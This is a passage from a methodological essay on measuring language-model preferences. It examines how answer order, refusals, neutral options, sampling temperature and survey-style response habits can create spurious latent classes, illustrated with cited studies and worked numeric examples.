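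Armstrong found that a first answer creates a state that outlasts it and influences the next answer, as a subagent's preferences would. But the state seems to have little specific content, since the same direction produced the effect for sports, foods, animals and professions. Removing that direction also changed how some language models answered isolated questions, and Armstrong infers that it carries part of their general disposition to say yes or no. In the later release of Qwen3 4B, replacing a system prompt about taking a survey with one about being a helpful assistant raised the share of pairs that moved in the same direction as the first answer from 12% to 81%. It is hard to see why changing the prompt would reverse the influence of an opinion about politicians.

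An earlier answer may affect a later one because the model is imitating a person well. In the main prompt, Armstrong told the language models to answer as a randomly selected adult, and an earlier answer is information about which adult that is. Someone who thinks most politicians are honest probably also finds them trustworthy, so a good imitation should let one answer affect the other. On this reading, the classes would belong to the population that the language model imitates, as they do with assigned roles.

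If a model's answers came from a fixed population of respondents, learning the answer to the first question would shift the log odds of the second by exactly as much as learning the second shifts the first, so the two shifts would have the same sign. Armstrong found that the sign depends mainly on which question comes second. This is hard to reconcile with that symmetry in language models where an earlier answer shifts the answers to some questions positively and others negatively.

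*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) suggests a stricter standard for preferences in general. If a language model really prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. The study used 100 series of seven statements, each series running from a weakened to a strengthened version of one outcome, and compared every statement with 30 fixed alternatives. GPT-5.4 chose stronger versions at least as often as weaker ones throughout a series in only 41% of these comparisons, or 59% when it could reason first. A single small dip counts as a failure, so these figures may make its preferences look less coherent than they are.

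The same idea works within a conversation. Suppose a language model has just answered "Yes" to "Is A better than B?" If that answer created a preference for A, the model should choose an improved A over B and say "No" to "Is B better than A?" If it created only a lean towards "Yes", the model will also tend to say "Yes" to the reversed question. Armstrong's experiments cannot settle this because they used only yes-or-no and true-or-false answers. However, a direction shared by unrelated topics looks much more like a lean towards an answer word than a preference.

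## What happens when refusals are dropped or forced into a choice?

In every example so far, the language model named one of the options. In practice it may also refuse, reply that the choice depends on missing details, call the options equally good, or produce text with no readable choice. A utility gap of zero represents declared indifference well but "it depends" badly, because the model may have firm preferences once the details are given. A refusal can hide any preference, and garbled output may have nothing to do with preferences.

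Software easily misclassifies responses that don't clearly choose one option. In Huang's study of yes-or-no bias, the rule for detecting refusals flagged 121 results from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Of these, 118 engaged with a moral question but declined to answer it on a numeric scale. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (Weeber, Hinz and colleagues, 2026) found that models without instruction training often ignored the answer format or listed several answers, while instruction-trained models occasionally refused, for example to make a hiring decision. Some programs take the first A, B or C in the text as the answer. *What the Abstention Option Measures* (Rath, 2026) calculated that this shortcut would have contaminated up to 91% of the results for some small models, almost always by recording "A".

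Researchers usually discard non-answers, force a choice, or model non-answers as outcomes in their own right. Chawla and colleagues discarded any answer that named neither label. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues, 2026) forced a choice by removing the "unknown" answer from BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes.

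### Which answers go missing

Suppose a language model would choose A over B 70% of the time, but one wording makes it refuse 60% of the times it would have chosen A. It never refuses when it would have chosen B. The table shows the results for 100 questions in each wording.

| Wording | A | B | Refusals | A's share after discarding refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triggers no refusals | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70% |
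| Triggers refusals | 28 | 30 | 42 | 48% |

If each wording counts as one respondent, a mixture model will find one class with a clear preference for A and another with a slight preference for B, even though the language model's own preference is the same in both.

Let r_A be the chance that the model refuses when it would have chosen A, and r_B the same for B. After discarding, the utility gap becomes

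recorded gap = true gap + ln(1 − r_A) − ln(1 − r_B)

In the example, the gap falls by 0.92, from 0.85 to −0.07. If each option has its own refusal rate, regardless of what it is paired with, the remaining answers still follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, but options that trigger refusals get lower scores. The spurious class therefore has a perfectly consistent ranking, and a good fit doesn't rule out that refusals produced it.

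Refusals that depend only on the pair do less damage, since they remove A and B answers in proportion. But refusals can still undo the balancing of answer order if the model refuses one order more often. In the earlier example with a utility gap of 0.5 and a position bias of 1.5, A won 57.5% of the balanced answers. If the model refuses half of the questions that list A first, A wins only 47% of the remaining answers. Chawla and colleagues pooled their conditions after discarding answers, so this could affect their data, although they expected the number of usable answers to vary only slightly between pairs.

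Rerunning refused prompts doesn't solve the selection problem. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), prompts on political topics included a biography of the user. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 17.9% of them at first, and the researchers reran those prompts. Rerunning restores equal numbers of answers in each condition, but in the example above, the first answer that isn't a refusal would still be A only 48% of the time.

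Real refusals can be very uneven. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, asked three small models about everyday dealings with people who had various mental health conditions, such as renting them a room. Llama 3.1 8B refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans, while the other two models refused none. In a second set of prompts, about what action to take, Llama refused 58 about North Koreans and 33 about Americans. A filter that recognised "I can't" only with a straight apostrophe would have missed 20 of the refusals in this second set, all about North Koreans, and cut the ratio of refusals between the two groups from 1.76 to 1.15.

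A high refusal rate doesn't necessarily mean uneven refusals. *Poli-Bias* (2026) used matched pairs of prompts about international conflicts. GPT-OSS-120B refused 21.1% of the prompts, but it refused only one prompt in the pair in 3.8% of pairs. Qwen3.5-397B refused 10.6% of the prompts, but it refused only one in 12.2% of pairs. Refusals also don't explain every bias. In Huang's study, refusals made up 4.3% of trials, mostly on two veterinary dilemmas, and the models with the largest yes-or-no bias refused less than 1% of the time.

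None of these studies could show what a model would have chosen if it had not refused. They make selective refusal plausible, but the 60% in the example is invented.

### What changes when a model may stay neutral

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested how much a neutral option matters. They compared the values that 24 language models endorse in general with the values behind their choices in specific dilemmas. To measure the general values, they took every pair from a set of 16 values, such as privacy and security, and asked which should take priority. To measure the values behind specific choices, they used 3,000 dilemmas and counted each choice as a win for the values that supported it.

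The models had to pick a side in the forced version, but in the expanded version they could also answer that the two were equal or that it depends. Mahajan and colleagues left these neutral answers out of the rankings. They then compared the general ranking with the one from the dilemmas using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

| General questions | Dilemmas | Rank correlation |
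|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | Varied widely; about 0.2 for LLaMA-3.1-405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced | Markedly higher overall; about 0.7 for LLaMA-3.1-405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

When neutral answers were available, the models chose them for between 48.2% and 100% of the general questions. Many of the forced answers to these questions therefore replace neutral ones. Mahajan and colleagues argue that the neutral option removes weak preferences and leaves the firm ones, which match behaviour better. In the dilemmas, some models were neutral so often that too few choices remained for a reliable ranking. The low correlations in the last row are thus weak evidence of conflicting values.

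The change from 0.2 to 0.7 means that LLaMA-3.1-405B gave different general rankings under the two formats. An analyst who pooled the formats might mistake these rankings for two sets of values. The rankings could still be similar, because two rankings that correlate at 0.2 and 0.7 with a third can correlate at 0.84 with each other. The expanded questions also used new standardised wordings, so the neutral options may not account for the whole change.

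Among 16 models with known capability scores, more capable models had more consistent values when only the general questions allowed neutral answers (a correlation of 0.58), but there was no significant relationship when every question forced a choice. Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's general ranking into its system prompt and told it to follow that ranking in the dilemmas. This often made the model's choices match the ranking less well, including for the Claude models, so it is doubtful that the general rankings describe priorities the models can readily apply.

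Other studies found that preferences can persist when models are given a neutral option. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) tested which sources language models trust when two sources conflict. With "Can't be answered" as a third option, 11 of 13 models ranked the source types exactly as they had under forced choice.

Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, added "Prefer not to answer" to five tests of social bias and concluded that it had only a marginal effect on the remaining choices. For gender, however, the gap between the two options' shares changed by more than five percentage points in 23 of 50 combinations of model and test. Fifteen of these changes came from the two tests where the models declined most often. In one of those tests, which asked who should receive an advantage, Llama 3.1 70B chose one sex in 89% of answers when it had to pick a man or a woman.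 With the third option, the model declined 92% of the time, and the leading sex's share of the remaining choices was 66%. Selective refusal could cause such a drop, but the extra option may also have changed how the model handled the question.

### How missing answers add classes

Lee's 2012 simulations measured how missing answers affect the number of classes. In them, 600 or 1,200 people from one or two classes took tests with 10 or 30 questions. Lee removed 10% or 20% of the answers to selected questions in two ways. In the first, people with low scores on the other questions skipped more often. This is called "missing at random" because the recorded answers explain the gaps. In the second, called "missing not at random", skipping depended on the missing answer itself. In the 20% version, people skipped 30% of the questions they would have got wrong and 10% of those they would have got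 right. A model's refusals are also missing not at random if they depend on the option it would have chosen.

Lee chose the number of classes with BIC and with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which penalises extra parameters less heavily. AIC selected the right number in 68% of complete data sets, 65% of those with answers missing at random, and 62% of those with answers missing not at random. When it was wrong, it always selected an extra class. Missing answers hardly affected BIC. They did much less harm than the wrong formula Alexeev and colleagues studied, with which AIC almost never selected the right number.

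This modest effect probably understates the risk for choice data. Lee's 30% and 10% skipping rates raise the log odds of a correct answer by only 0.25, and by the same amount for everyone, so a Rasch model can largely account for the change by treating the question as easier. A wording that triggers refusals shifts one group of answers but not the other, and mixture models are designed to find such differences between groups.

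Treating non-answers differently can also move people between classes without changing the number of classes. *Variable Selection for Latent Class Analysis* (2015) sorted 425 patients with back pain into three classes. Counting "Don't know" as an extra category for one clinical criterion still gave three classes, but 68 patients moved to a different one.

### What a coin toss can absorb

The coin toss in Chawla and colleagues' formula works well if a model that would rather refuse instead picks either answer with equal probability, and if it guesses this way equally often for every pair. Within one class, the coin toss can't represent a model that guesses between two children but has a firm preference between two executives.

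It also cannot reproduce the effect of refusals that fall mainly on one option, because it only moves a winning rate towards 50%. It can lower a rate of 70% to 55%, but not to the 48% in the refusal example.

Answers that a model describes as random often favour one side too. Marcuzzi and colleagues looked for pairs of answers in which a model described its choice as random both before and after they swapped the options. Random choices would pick the same target both times in half of these pairs, but the share was above 55% in 45 of 50 combinations of model and test. They found these pairs by searching for key phrases, which is a crude method, so they also told the models to answer randomly. Qwen3.6 35B then came close to an even split on four of the five tests, but most of the other models still strongly favoured one side on several tests.

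### When refusing is the preference

Discarding refusals can also remove a real preference from the data. Suppose a language model is asked 100 times which of two people to save. It refuses 95 times and chooses the younger person in four of the other five. Without the refusals, the data show an 80% preference for the younger person, but the model's most consistent tendency is to avoid choosing between lives.

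Refusals might be the best evidence for one kind of subagent. In Wentworth's committee with vetoes, disagreement leads to no trade. The closest equivalent in a forced choice is a refusal to choose. A researcher who discards refusals would therefore also discard the evidence of these disagreements.

But models can also learn to refuse out of habit. Rath found that small models trained on examples of refusals chose an option to abstain on up to 95% of science questions, although abstaining was never correct. Without that option, they answered as accurately as before the training. Other models abstain too rarely. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 chose "none of the above" for 61% of problems that had no solution, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for only 3%. A model's abstention rate is therefore a poor measure of how often it lacks a preference.

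A single refusal may also be due to chance. When Rath repeated questions with a different random seed, up to 27% of one model's abstentions became stereotyped answers, compared with under 1% for the two models that abstained most reliably. If a refusal reflects a value, it should usually recur when researchers repeat or paraphrase the question, and become rarer when they remove the objectionable content.

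Keeping refusals in the data makes such checks possible. Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting refusal rates separately, with a third category for models that give a disclaimer and then answer. In the first table, the full counts show that the model chose B 30 times under each wording, but under the second, refusals replaced 42 of the A answers. This suggests that the second wording suppressed A answers without changing the preference. Data from the second wording alone would not be enough to tell, because the model's underlying preference for A could be anywhere from 28%, if it would have chosen B every time it refused, to 70%, if it would have chosen A every time.

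A statistical model can also treat willingness to answer as a separate trait. *A multidimensional latent class IRT model for non-ignorable missing responses* (2014) does this for test-takers by modelling a latent tendency to respond as well as their abilities. In choice data, the same approach would allow a language model to refuse more often under one wording than another but rank the options the same way under both.

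## Can sampling temperature look like a difference in values?

Extra classes can also come from a setting that has nothing to do with the question. Before a language model picks its next token (a word or part of a word), it computes a logit, or score, for every possible token. The softmax rule divides each logit by the sampling temperature τ, takes the exponential, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. For two answers, A and B, the logits act as the scores and the rule becomes

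p(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap / τ))

At a temperature of 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. With a gap of 1, the model picks A 73% of the time at temperature 1, 88% at 0.5 and over 99% at 0.2. The logits are the same each time, but someone who saw only the answers might infer a mild preference at temperature 1 and a strong one at 0.2.

### Temperature as noise

Economists often describe choice with a random utility model, in which a chooser adds random noise to the utility of each option and takes the option with the highest total. Buchanan and Foster proved that softmax sampling of a one-token answer is exactly this kind of model. The utilities are the logits, and the noise is τ times a random draw from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. To prove this, they fix the noise on one token, multiply the chances that each other token's total is lower, and average over every value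 the fixed noise could take. With two options, the proof is shorter because the difference between two independent Gumbel draws follows a logistic distribution, which gives the formula above for the chance that A has the higher total.

Temperature is the noise scale, at least for one-token answers. Economists must infer both utility and noise from people's choices, whereas a researcher with an open-weight model can read the utility directly and set the noise.

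Temperature also changes how often the model produces something other than A or B. At temperature 1, Llama 3.1 70B assigned about a quarter of its probability to other tokens. At a given temperature, the odds of A against B depend only on the logits of A and B, so discarding the other tokens does not change them.

### The prompt changes the scale too

A language model can also respond more or less strongly to the same options at a fixed temperature. In their study of investment portfolios, Buchanan and Foster defined a portfolio's utility as its expected return minus a risk-aversion parameter β times the sum of the squared return and the squared standard deviation. A scale factor κ converts utility into logits, so choices depend on the utility difference multiplied by κ/τ, where τ is the temperature.

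At temperature 1, κ, a model's sensitivity to differences in utility, ranged from 0.04 for Llama 3.1 8B to 1.48 for Gemma 4 31B. If one portfolio is better by two units of utility, Gemma picks it 95% of the time and Llama 52%. The sampled answers depend on κ and the temperature τ only through the ratio κ/τ, so if a provider hides the temperature, nobody can tell a sensitive model sampled at a high temperature from a less sensitive one sampled at a low temperature.

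Buchanan and Foster estimated both numbers for three versions of the prompt. The baseline described the portfolios in sentences, the second version put the figures in a compact list, and the third used more neutral wording. The table gives β in thousandths.

| Language model | κ, baseline | κ, compact | κ, neutral | β, baseline | β, compact | β, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.48 | 1.16 | 1.47 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
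| Qwen 3 14B | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 7.9 | 6.5 | 5.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 11.4 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 9.1 | 0.2 | 5.8 |

The compact list lowered Gemma 4's κ by 22% and left its risk aversion almost unchanged. This has the same effect on its choices as raising the temperature from 1 to 1.28. Ministral's κ rose by only 18%, but its risk aversion fell by more than half, so the compact list changed the trade-off itself. For Llama 3.1 8B, both κ and risk aversion changed a great deal. When a study pools several prompts, the noise scale can therefore vary even if the temperature is fixed.

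### Pooling two temperatures

Suppose a language model ranks A above B above C, with a gap of 1 between A and B and 2 between B and C. An analyst combines equal numbers of answers from a run at temperature 1 and a run at 0.2.

| Pair | Gap | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.2 | Pooled | Pooled log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 73.1% | 99.3% | 86.2% | 1.83 |
| B over C | 2 | 88.1% | over 99.9% | 94.0% | 2.76 |
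| A over C | 3 | 95.3% | over 99.9% | 97.6% | 3.72 |

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first two log odds imply log odds of 4.59 for A over C, or a rate of 99.0%, but the pooled log odds are 3.72, or 97.6%. The best single set of scores misses each of the three rates by about one percentage point. Adding a second class removes the error completely if one class has score gaps of 1, 2 and 3 and the other has 5, 10 and 15.

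The second class improves the fit by about 0.0017 nats per answer, even though the error looks small. With about 150,000 answers, a slightly larger improvement of 0.002 was enough for BIC to favor adding a class of 50 parameters. Differences in scale between prompts would usually have a smaller effect. In Buchanan and Foster's three prompts, each model's highest κ was no more than about twice its lowest, whereas the two temperatures here differ by a factor of five. If two scales differ by a factor of two, with the same three gaps at the higher scale, pooling them gives A over C 88.5% of the time, where Bradley–Terry predicts 89.7%.

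If every pair of options has the same mix of temperatures, the mixing cannot explain the violations of strong stochastic transitivity that Chawla and colleagues found, because the pooled choice rate still rises with the utility gap. Violations can occur when the temperature differs between pairs. For example, with utility gaps of 1 between neighbours, A beats B and B beats C 99.3% of the time at temperature 0.2. If the A–C answers come from a run at temperature 1, A beats C only 88% of the time, which no mixture of rankings can reproduce.

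### What a scale class looks like

Two classes that differ only in noise have the same ranking. After the analyst sets each class's scores to sum to zero, one class's scores equal the other's multiplied by a positive constant, so plotting one set against the other gives a straight line through the origin.

The same test works with trade-offs. Suppose that at temperature 1 a harbour view adds 0.6 to the utility of a hotel room and each extra HK$100 in price subtracts 0.3, so the view is worth HK$200. At temperature 0.2 the two numbers become 3 and 1.5, and the view is still worth HK$200. Hess (2026), in *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space*, gives the general result for latent class models with a price. If each feature is worth the same amount of money to every class, the classes differ only in scale.

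Raw scores don't reliably show whether two classes have different values, because a score of 10 in one class and 2 in another may reflect the same preference with different amounts of noise. Davis, Kragt and Burton (2020), in *Scale heterogeneity and its implications for discrete choice analysis*, used two choice experiments to show that reported parameters depend on arbitrary decisions about how to normalise them.

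Temperature alone cannot explain a reversed ranking, where one class usually picks A over B and another usually picks B over A. For one-token answers, the option with the higher logit is chosen more than half of the time at every temperature. Two classes with the same ranking can also differ in more than noise. If the gaps between successive options are 1 and 2 in one class and 10 and 5 in the other, the order is the same, but the second step matters more in the first class and the first step matters more in the other.

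Fitted classes don't always show the pattern clearly. In the example, a class with 90% of the weight that ranks A above B above C, plus a class with 10% that ranks B above A, would fit the three pooled rates as well as the original mixture does. An analyst with only three options could therefore mistake an effect of temperature for a reversed ranking. More options help, because exact win rates for five or more almost always determine a two-class mixture. Very noisy classes remain difficult even then, because their gaps are all close to zero and the ratios between them are unreliable.

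Averaging over answer order can also hide the pattern, because temperature divides the position term as well as the utility gap. With a position bias of 1.5, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.2 raises the balanced win rate from 80% to 96% for a utility gap of 2, but lowers it from 57.5% to 50.3% for a gap of 0.5. Comparing the classes separately for each order, or averaging log odds, avoids this problem.

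### The dispute over noise and taste in people

Some survey respondents choose more consistently than others, even though people have no temperature setting. Economists call this scale heterogeneity. It can arise because some people's choices depend more on things the survey leaves out. Several choice modellers have argued that much of the apparent variation in taste is variation in scale. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* (Fiebig, Keane and colleagues, 2010) develops a model that gives each person their own tastes and a scale that multiplies them. Many researchers later used this model and claimed to have separated taste from scale.

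Hess and Rose (2012), in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, replied that this cannot work, because choices reveal only the product of scale and taste. Someone who gives price a weight of 1 and comfort a weight of 2 has the same choice probabilities as someone with weights of 3 and 6 and three times as much noise. They argued that when the newer model fits better, it does so because it allows more flexible distributions.

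*Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models* (Hess and Train, 2017) illustrates the problem with people buying household appliances. Suppose buyers' sensitivities to rebates and to cheap financing have a correlation of 0.3. Differences in noise push the correlation up, since buyers whose choices are less noisy seem to respond more to both offers. A general liking for incentives also pushes it up, while buyers who want rebates because they dislike borrowing pull it down. We can't tell from the choices how much each of these contributes to the 0.3.

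The dispute extends to scale-adjusted latent class models, which Magidson and Vermunt proposed in 2005. These models sort people into classes by taste and allow different noise levels within each class. Hess and Train point out that ordinary latent classes can already represent differences in noise. Two taste classes with two noise levels are four classes with restrictions on their scores. They are less flexible than four unrestricted classes, but they will probably fit better than two ordinary classes whether or not noise is the cause.

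For a language model, a more useful comparison is between two unrestricted classes and one ranking with two noise levels. With 50 options, two unrestricted Bradley–Terry classes need 99 free parameters. One ranking with two noise levels needs 51: 49 scores, one ratio between the noise levels and one class weight. If the smaller model fits about as well, there is no reason to infer a second ranking from the choices. This wouldn't prove that noise is the cause, because a second source with the same ranking but stronger preferences would produce the same choices. But a difference in strength alone doesn't support the claim that a language model contains subagents with conflicting values.

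Hess and Rose seem right about what choices alone can reveal, but they make an exception for studies that tie the scale to a measured quantity. Sampling temperature is such a quantity, because the researcher sets it and can record it. An analyst can divide the utility gaps by the recorded temperature and check whether the second class disappears. Buchanan and Foster suggest repeating the estimates at several fixed temperatures. If the formula holds, the fitted weights should shrink as the temperature rises, while risk aversion stays the same.

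Neither method accounts for changes in κ between prompts, which nobody sets or records. To account for them, the analyst has to estimate a separate scale for each prompt. Hess and Rose warn that even a scale tied to measured information can reflect differences in taste that the model leaves out.

### Temperature zero and truncated sampling

At temperature 0, a model gives nearly the same answer each time a prompt is repeated, so a hundred repeats provide little more information than one. If each prompt always gets the same answer, a pair tested with four prompt versions and two orders has eight distinct prompts and only nine possible win rates, from 0/8 to 8/8. Any classes in such data must come from differences between prompts or pairs.

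The formula implies an infinitely steep choice curve at this temperature. Reusens and colleagues still usually estimated finite weights from hotel choices, because fixed weights on seven room features could not predict every answer. When they told Gemini 3.1 Pro that the user was a student on a tight budget, it always picked the cheaper room, so price predicted every choice and the choice model had no finite estimate.

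They also ran the dilemmas ten times in each order at temperature 0.7. The amounts the models would pay for room features were generally similar to those at temperature 0, with the widest spread for Llama 3.3 70B and the narrowest for Gemini. A change of scale would produce this similarity, but each amount is a ratio of weights, so it cannot show whether the weights themselves shrank as predicted. The GPT-5 family can't be compared this way because it does not accept a temperature of 0.

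Another common setting, top-p, breaks the proportional pattern. It keeps only the most probable tokens, up to a chosen total probability. With a limit of 0.9 and a temperature of 1, a model still picks the more likely answer 73% of the time when the gap is 1. When the gap is 3, it picks that answer 100% of the time instead of 95%, because the answer's probability alone exceeds the limit. Buchanan and Foster turned top-p off.

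### When the model reasons first

Buchanan and Foster limit their result to a single token chosen without extended deliberation. If a model writes out its reasoning first, temperature affects every token of that reasoning, and the reasoning affects the choice. In their test with written reasoning, κ rose from 0.04 to 0.18 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.31 to 0.61 for Qwen 3 8B, but hardly changed for Gemma 2 9B. Rescaling these estimates would not predict choices at another temperature, because the reasoning would change too.

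If a model reasons before it chooses, temperature can even reverse its preference. Suppose the first word of the reasoning determines the choice. At temperature 1, one opening word has a probability of 30% and leads to A, while ten others have 7% each and lead to B. The model therefore picks B 70% of the time. At temperature 0.5 it picks A 65% of the time, and at 0.2 over 99%, because lowering the temperature shifts probability towards the most likely opening word. For models that reason first, opposite rankings in two classes therefore do not rule out temperature as the cause.

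Even at one temperature, the answers in this example come from two kinds of reasoning, so a mixture model with two classes would describe something real. But the openings carry separate preferences only if each favours the same kinds of options across many different choices. An opening word that happens to lead to A in one question may have no consistent effect in the next.

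## How did survey researchers separate answering habits from opinions?

Survey researchers have known since the 1950s that people's answers depend partly on how they use an answer scale (Morren, 2011, *The Survey Response*). A response style is a habit of answering that does not depend on the question's content. The two best-known styles are acquiescence, a tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content, and extreme response style, a tendency to choose the ends of the scale.

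Either habit can split people who hold the same opinion into classes. Suppose everyone in a survey agrees with 90% of the statements in favour of immigration and disagrees with the rest, on a scale from 1 ("totally disagree") to 5 ("totally agree"). Half of them always answer 5 or 1, and the other half always answer 4 or 2. The first group averages 4.6 and the second 3.8. A mixture model will find two classes that look like enthusiasts and lukewarm supporters.

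Suppose that nobody has a view on immigration, but half of respondents have a habit of agreeing, which raises their chance of agreeing from 50% to 73%. On ten statements in favour of immigration, they give 7.3 favourable answers on average, while the others give five. If the researcher reverses five statements, so that agreeing with them means opposing immigration, both groups average five. The mixture model will still find two classes, but one of them now agrees with statements that contradict each other, which points to a habit. Reversing statements does not help with extreme responding, because it only swaps the ends of the scale.

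Classes like these appear in real surveys. *Psychometric benefits of self-chosen rating scales over given rating scales* (2024) fitted a mixture model to ratings on a four-point scale. The largest class, 58% of people, used all four answers evenly, while 30% preferred the first and the last. In *Using a Mixed IRT Model to Assess the Scale Usage*, one class used an eleven-point scale much like a yes-or-no question, rating job security almost entirely with 0 or 10.

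### A style factor across unrelated questions

A single "totally agree" may come from a strong opinion or from a habit of choosing the ends of the scale, but answers on unrelated topics help tell them apart. Someone who feels strongly about immigration won't necessarily feel strongly about whether children should live at home until they marry. If the same people choose the ends of the scale on both topics, habit is the more likely explanation.

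Ordinary factor analysis cannot represent extreme responding because it assumes that a higher score on a factor always moves an answer in the same direction, whereas an extreme responder is more likely to choose either end of the scale. In 2003 Guy Moors avoided this assumption by giving each answer category its own weight. His latent class factor model has content factors, each of which affects one set of questions, and a style factor that affects all of them. Each factor has a few ordered levels, such as −1, 0 and 1, and each combination of levels acts as a latent class.

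Morren, Gelissen and Vermunt developed the model further. In their version, a content factor must push answers steadily up or down the scale, while the style factor can follow any pattern. For a person with content level F and style level E, answer c (from 1 to 5) gets the score

score_c = a_c + c × b × F + s_c × E

and the chance of giving that answer is exp(score_c) divided by the sum of exp(score) over all five answers. Each question has its own a, b and s. (With two content factors, b and F belong to whichever one covers the question.)

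Morren applied this to 3,574 heads of household from the four largest ethnic minorities in the Netherlands. They had rated five statements about Dutch society and five about family life. For the statement that immigrants get many opportunities in the Netherlands, b was 1.03, so moving up one content level multiplied the odds of each answer over the one below it by 2.8. The statement's five style weights, from "totally disagree" to "totally agree", were 1.70, −1.32, −0.39, −1.13 and 1.13. Moving up one style level had a much larger effect on the choice between an extreme answer and the milder one next to it, multiplying the odds of "totally disagree" over "disagree" by about 20 and those of "totally agree" over "agree" by about 10.

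The table shows the BIC of four versions of the model, all with two content factors. Lower is better.

| Model | Content factors may follow any pattern | Content factors must push one way |
|---|---|---|
| No style factor | 88,516 | 90,467 |
| With style factor | 85,507 | 85,470 |

Without a style factor, the one-way restriction makes the fit much worse. The supposed content factors had absorbed the extreme responding, and both ends of the scale had positive weights. An analyst might have interpreted those factors as opinions about Dutch society and the family. With a style factor, the restricted model has the better BIC. Morren also tried a model with a style factor and only one content factor. That model's BIC was 87,080, so the style factor was not simply a substitute for the second topic.

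### A style class and a content class for each person

Van Rosmalen, van Herk and Groenen (2007), in *Identifying Unknown Response Styles*, did not decide in advance which styles to look for. They put each person in one of several style classes and, separately, in one of several content classes. The probability of all the answers that person i gives is

P(answers of i) = Σ_r Σ_s u_r × v_s × Π_t p(y_it | r, s)

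Here y_it is the person's rating on question t, u_r is the share of people in style class r, and v_s is the share in content class s. The chance of rating j on question t is

p(j | r, s) = exp(a_jr + c_jts) / Σ_k exp(a_kr + c_kts)

The term a_jr is the general appeal of rating j in style class r and is the same for every question. The term c_jts depends on the question and the content class. (The full model adds terms for country, age and education, and builds c from two dimensions to limit the number of unknowns.) The product over t is inside the sums, so a person keeps both memberships throughout the questionnaire. Multiplying u_r by v_s assumes that a person's style class is independent of their content class.

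The data came from a 1996 survey of 3,840 men in France, Italy, Germany, the United Kingdom and Spain. Each man rated the importance of nine values, such as security and excitement, from 1 (very important) to 9 (very unimportant). The researchers fitted models with up to 13 style classes and seven content classes, and compared them using the consistent Akaike information criterion (CAIC), which is similar to BIC. The table shows some of their results. As before, lower values are better.

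| Style classes | 1 content class | 4 content classes | 7 content classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120,273 | 116,753 | 116,037 |
| 2 | 116,201 | 113,368 | 112,949 |
| 11 | 111,593 | 110,156 | 110,267 |

The best-fitting model had 11 style classes and four content classes. With only one style class, the criterion kept improving up to seven content classes, the most the researchers tried. An analyst who ignored style would therefore have reported at least seven groups of men with different values instead of four. The extra groups made up for something missing from the formula, as they did in the simulated tests of Alexeev and colleagues. Two style classes with no content classes improved the fit almost as much as seven content classes did.

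One of the smallest style classes shows why it helps not to fix the styles beforehand. It contained 1.6% of the men, and about 85% of their ratings were 7, 8 or 9. They gave their highest numbers to the values that other men considered most important, averaging 8.3 for self-respect, against 2.0 overall, and 6.6 for belonging, against 3.8. Van Rosmalen and colleagues concluded that these men had read the scale backwards. Subtracting their averages from 10 gives 1.7 and 3.4, close to everyone else's. A simple count of their ratings would have labelled them as people who reject everything.

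The labels for the larger classes are less certain. The researchers classed 38% of the men as acquiescent because they mostly ticked the "important" end of the scale. But none of the nine values had a reversed version, so these men may have considered most of the values important.

A content class can also have more than one explanation. In one of the four, men rated a sense of belonging at 1.5 on average, compared with 5.2 in the largest class. This class included 64% of the Germans but no more than 20% of the men from any other country. The Germans had answered in German, so the translation may account for part of the difference, even though independent researchers had reviewed it. The model separates out only habits of using the scale, so a content class can also reflect reactions to wording.

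*Competing for the same value segments?* (2018) later used the model to study Dutch voters. It points out that a person who uses the ratings 1 and 2 can have the same values as one who uses 2 and 3, since only their average ratings differ.

### Changing the answer scale at random

*Exploring the effect of a middle response category on response style* (Moors, 2007) used a split-ballot experiment, in which people are randomly assigned to different versions of a questionnaire, to compare five answer categories with six, which leave no middle answer. An extreme response style factor appeared in both groups, and its effects were more consistent with six categories. The two content factors, family values and ethnocentrism, were fairly similar in both groups, although the family values statements fitted together less well with six categories.

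Random assignment gives the two groups the same mix of opinions, apart from chance differences. If the model separates opinions from habits successfully, the content factors should therefore be the same in both versions. By this standard, the model did well on ethnocentrism and less well on family values.

Kieruj and Moors (2013), in *Response style behavior*, ran a larger experiment with 6,843 members of a Dutch household panel. They used six versions of the answer scale, with 5, 6, 7, 9, 10 or 11 categories, and twelve statements about working mothers, nature and immigrants. They reversed half of the statements on each topic, which let them include acquiescence as a second style factor.

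Adding the extreme style factor lowered BIC by between 545 and 1,535 points in the six groups. Adding acquiescence alone lowered it by at most 41 points, and raised it slightly in two groups. An earlier study had found clear acquiescence with similar statements in a much longer face-to-face survey, so Kieruj and Moors suggest that tired respondents may agree more.

The researchers conclude that no choice of scale length prevents extreme responding. Their results support this, but don't show that the habit is equally strong on every scale, because they fitted a separate model to each group.

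### Error, or part of the person?

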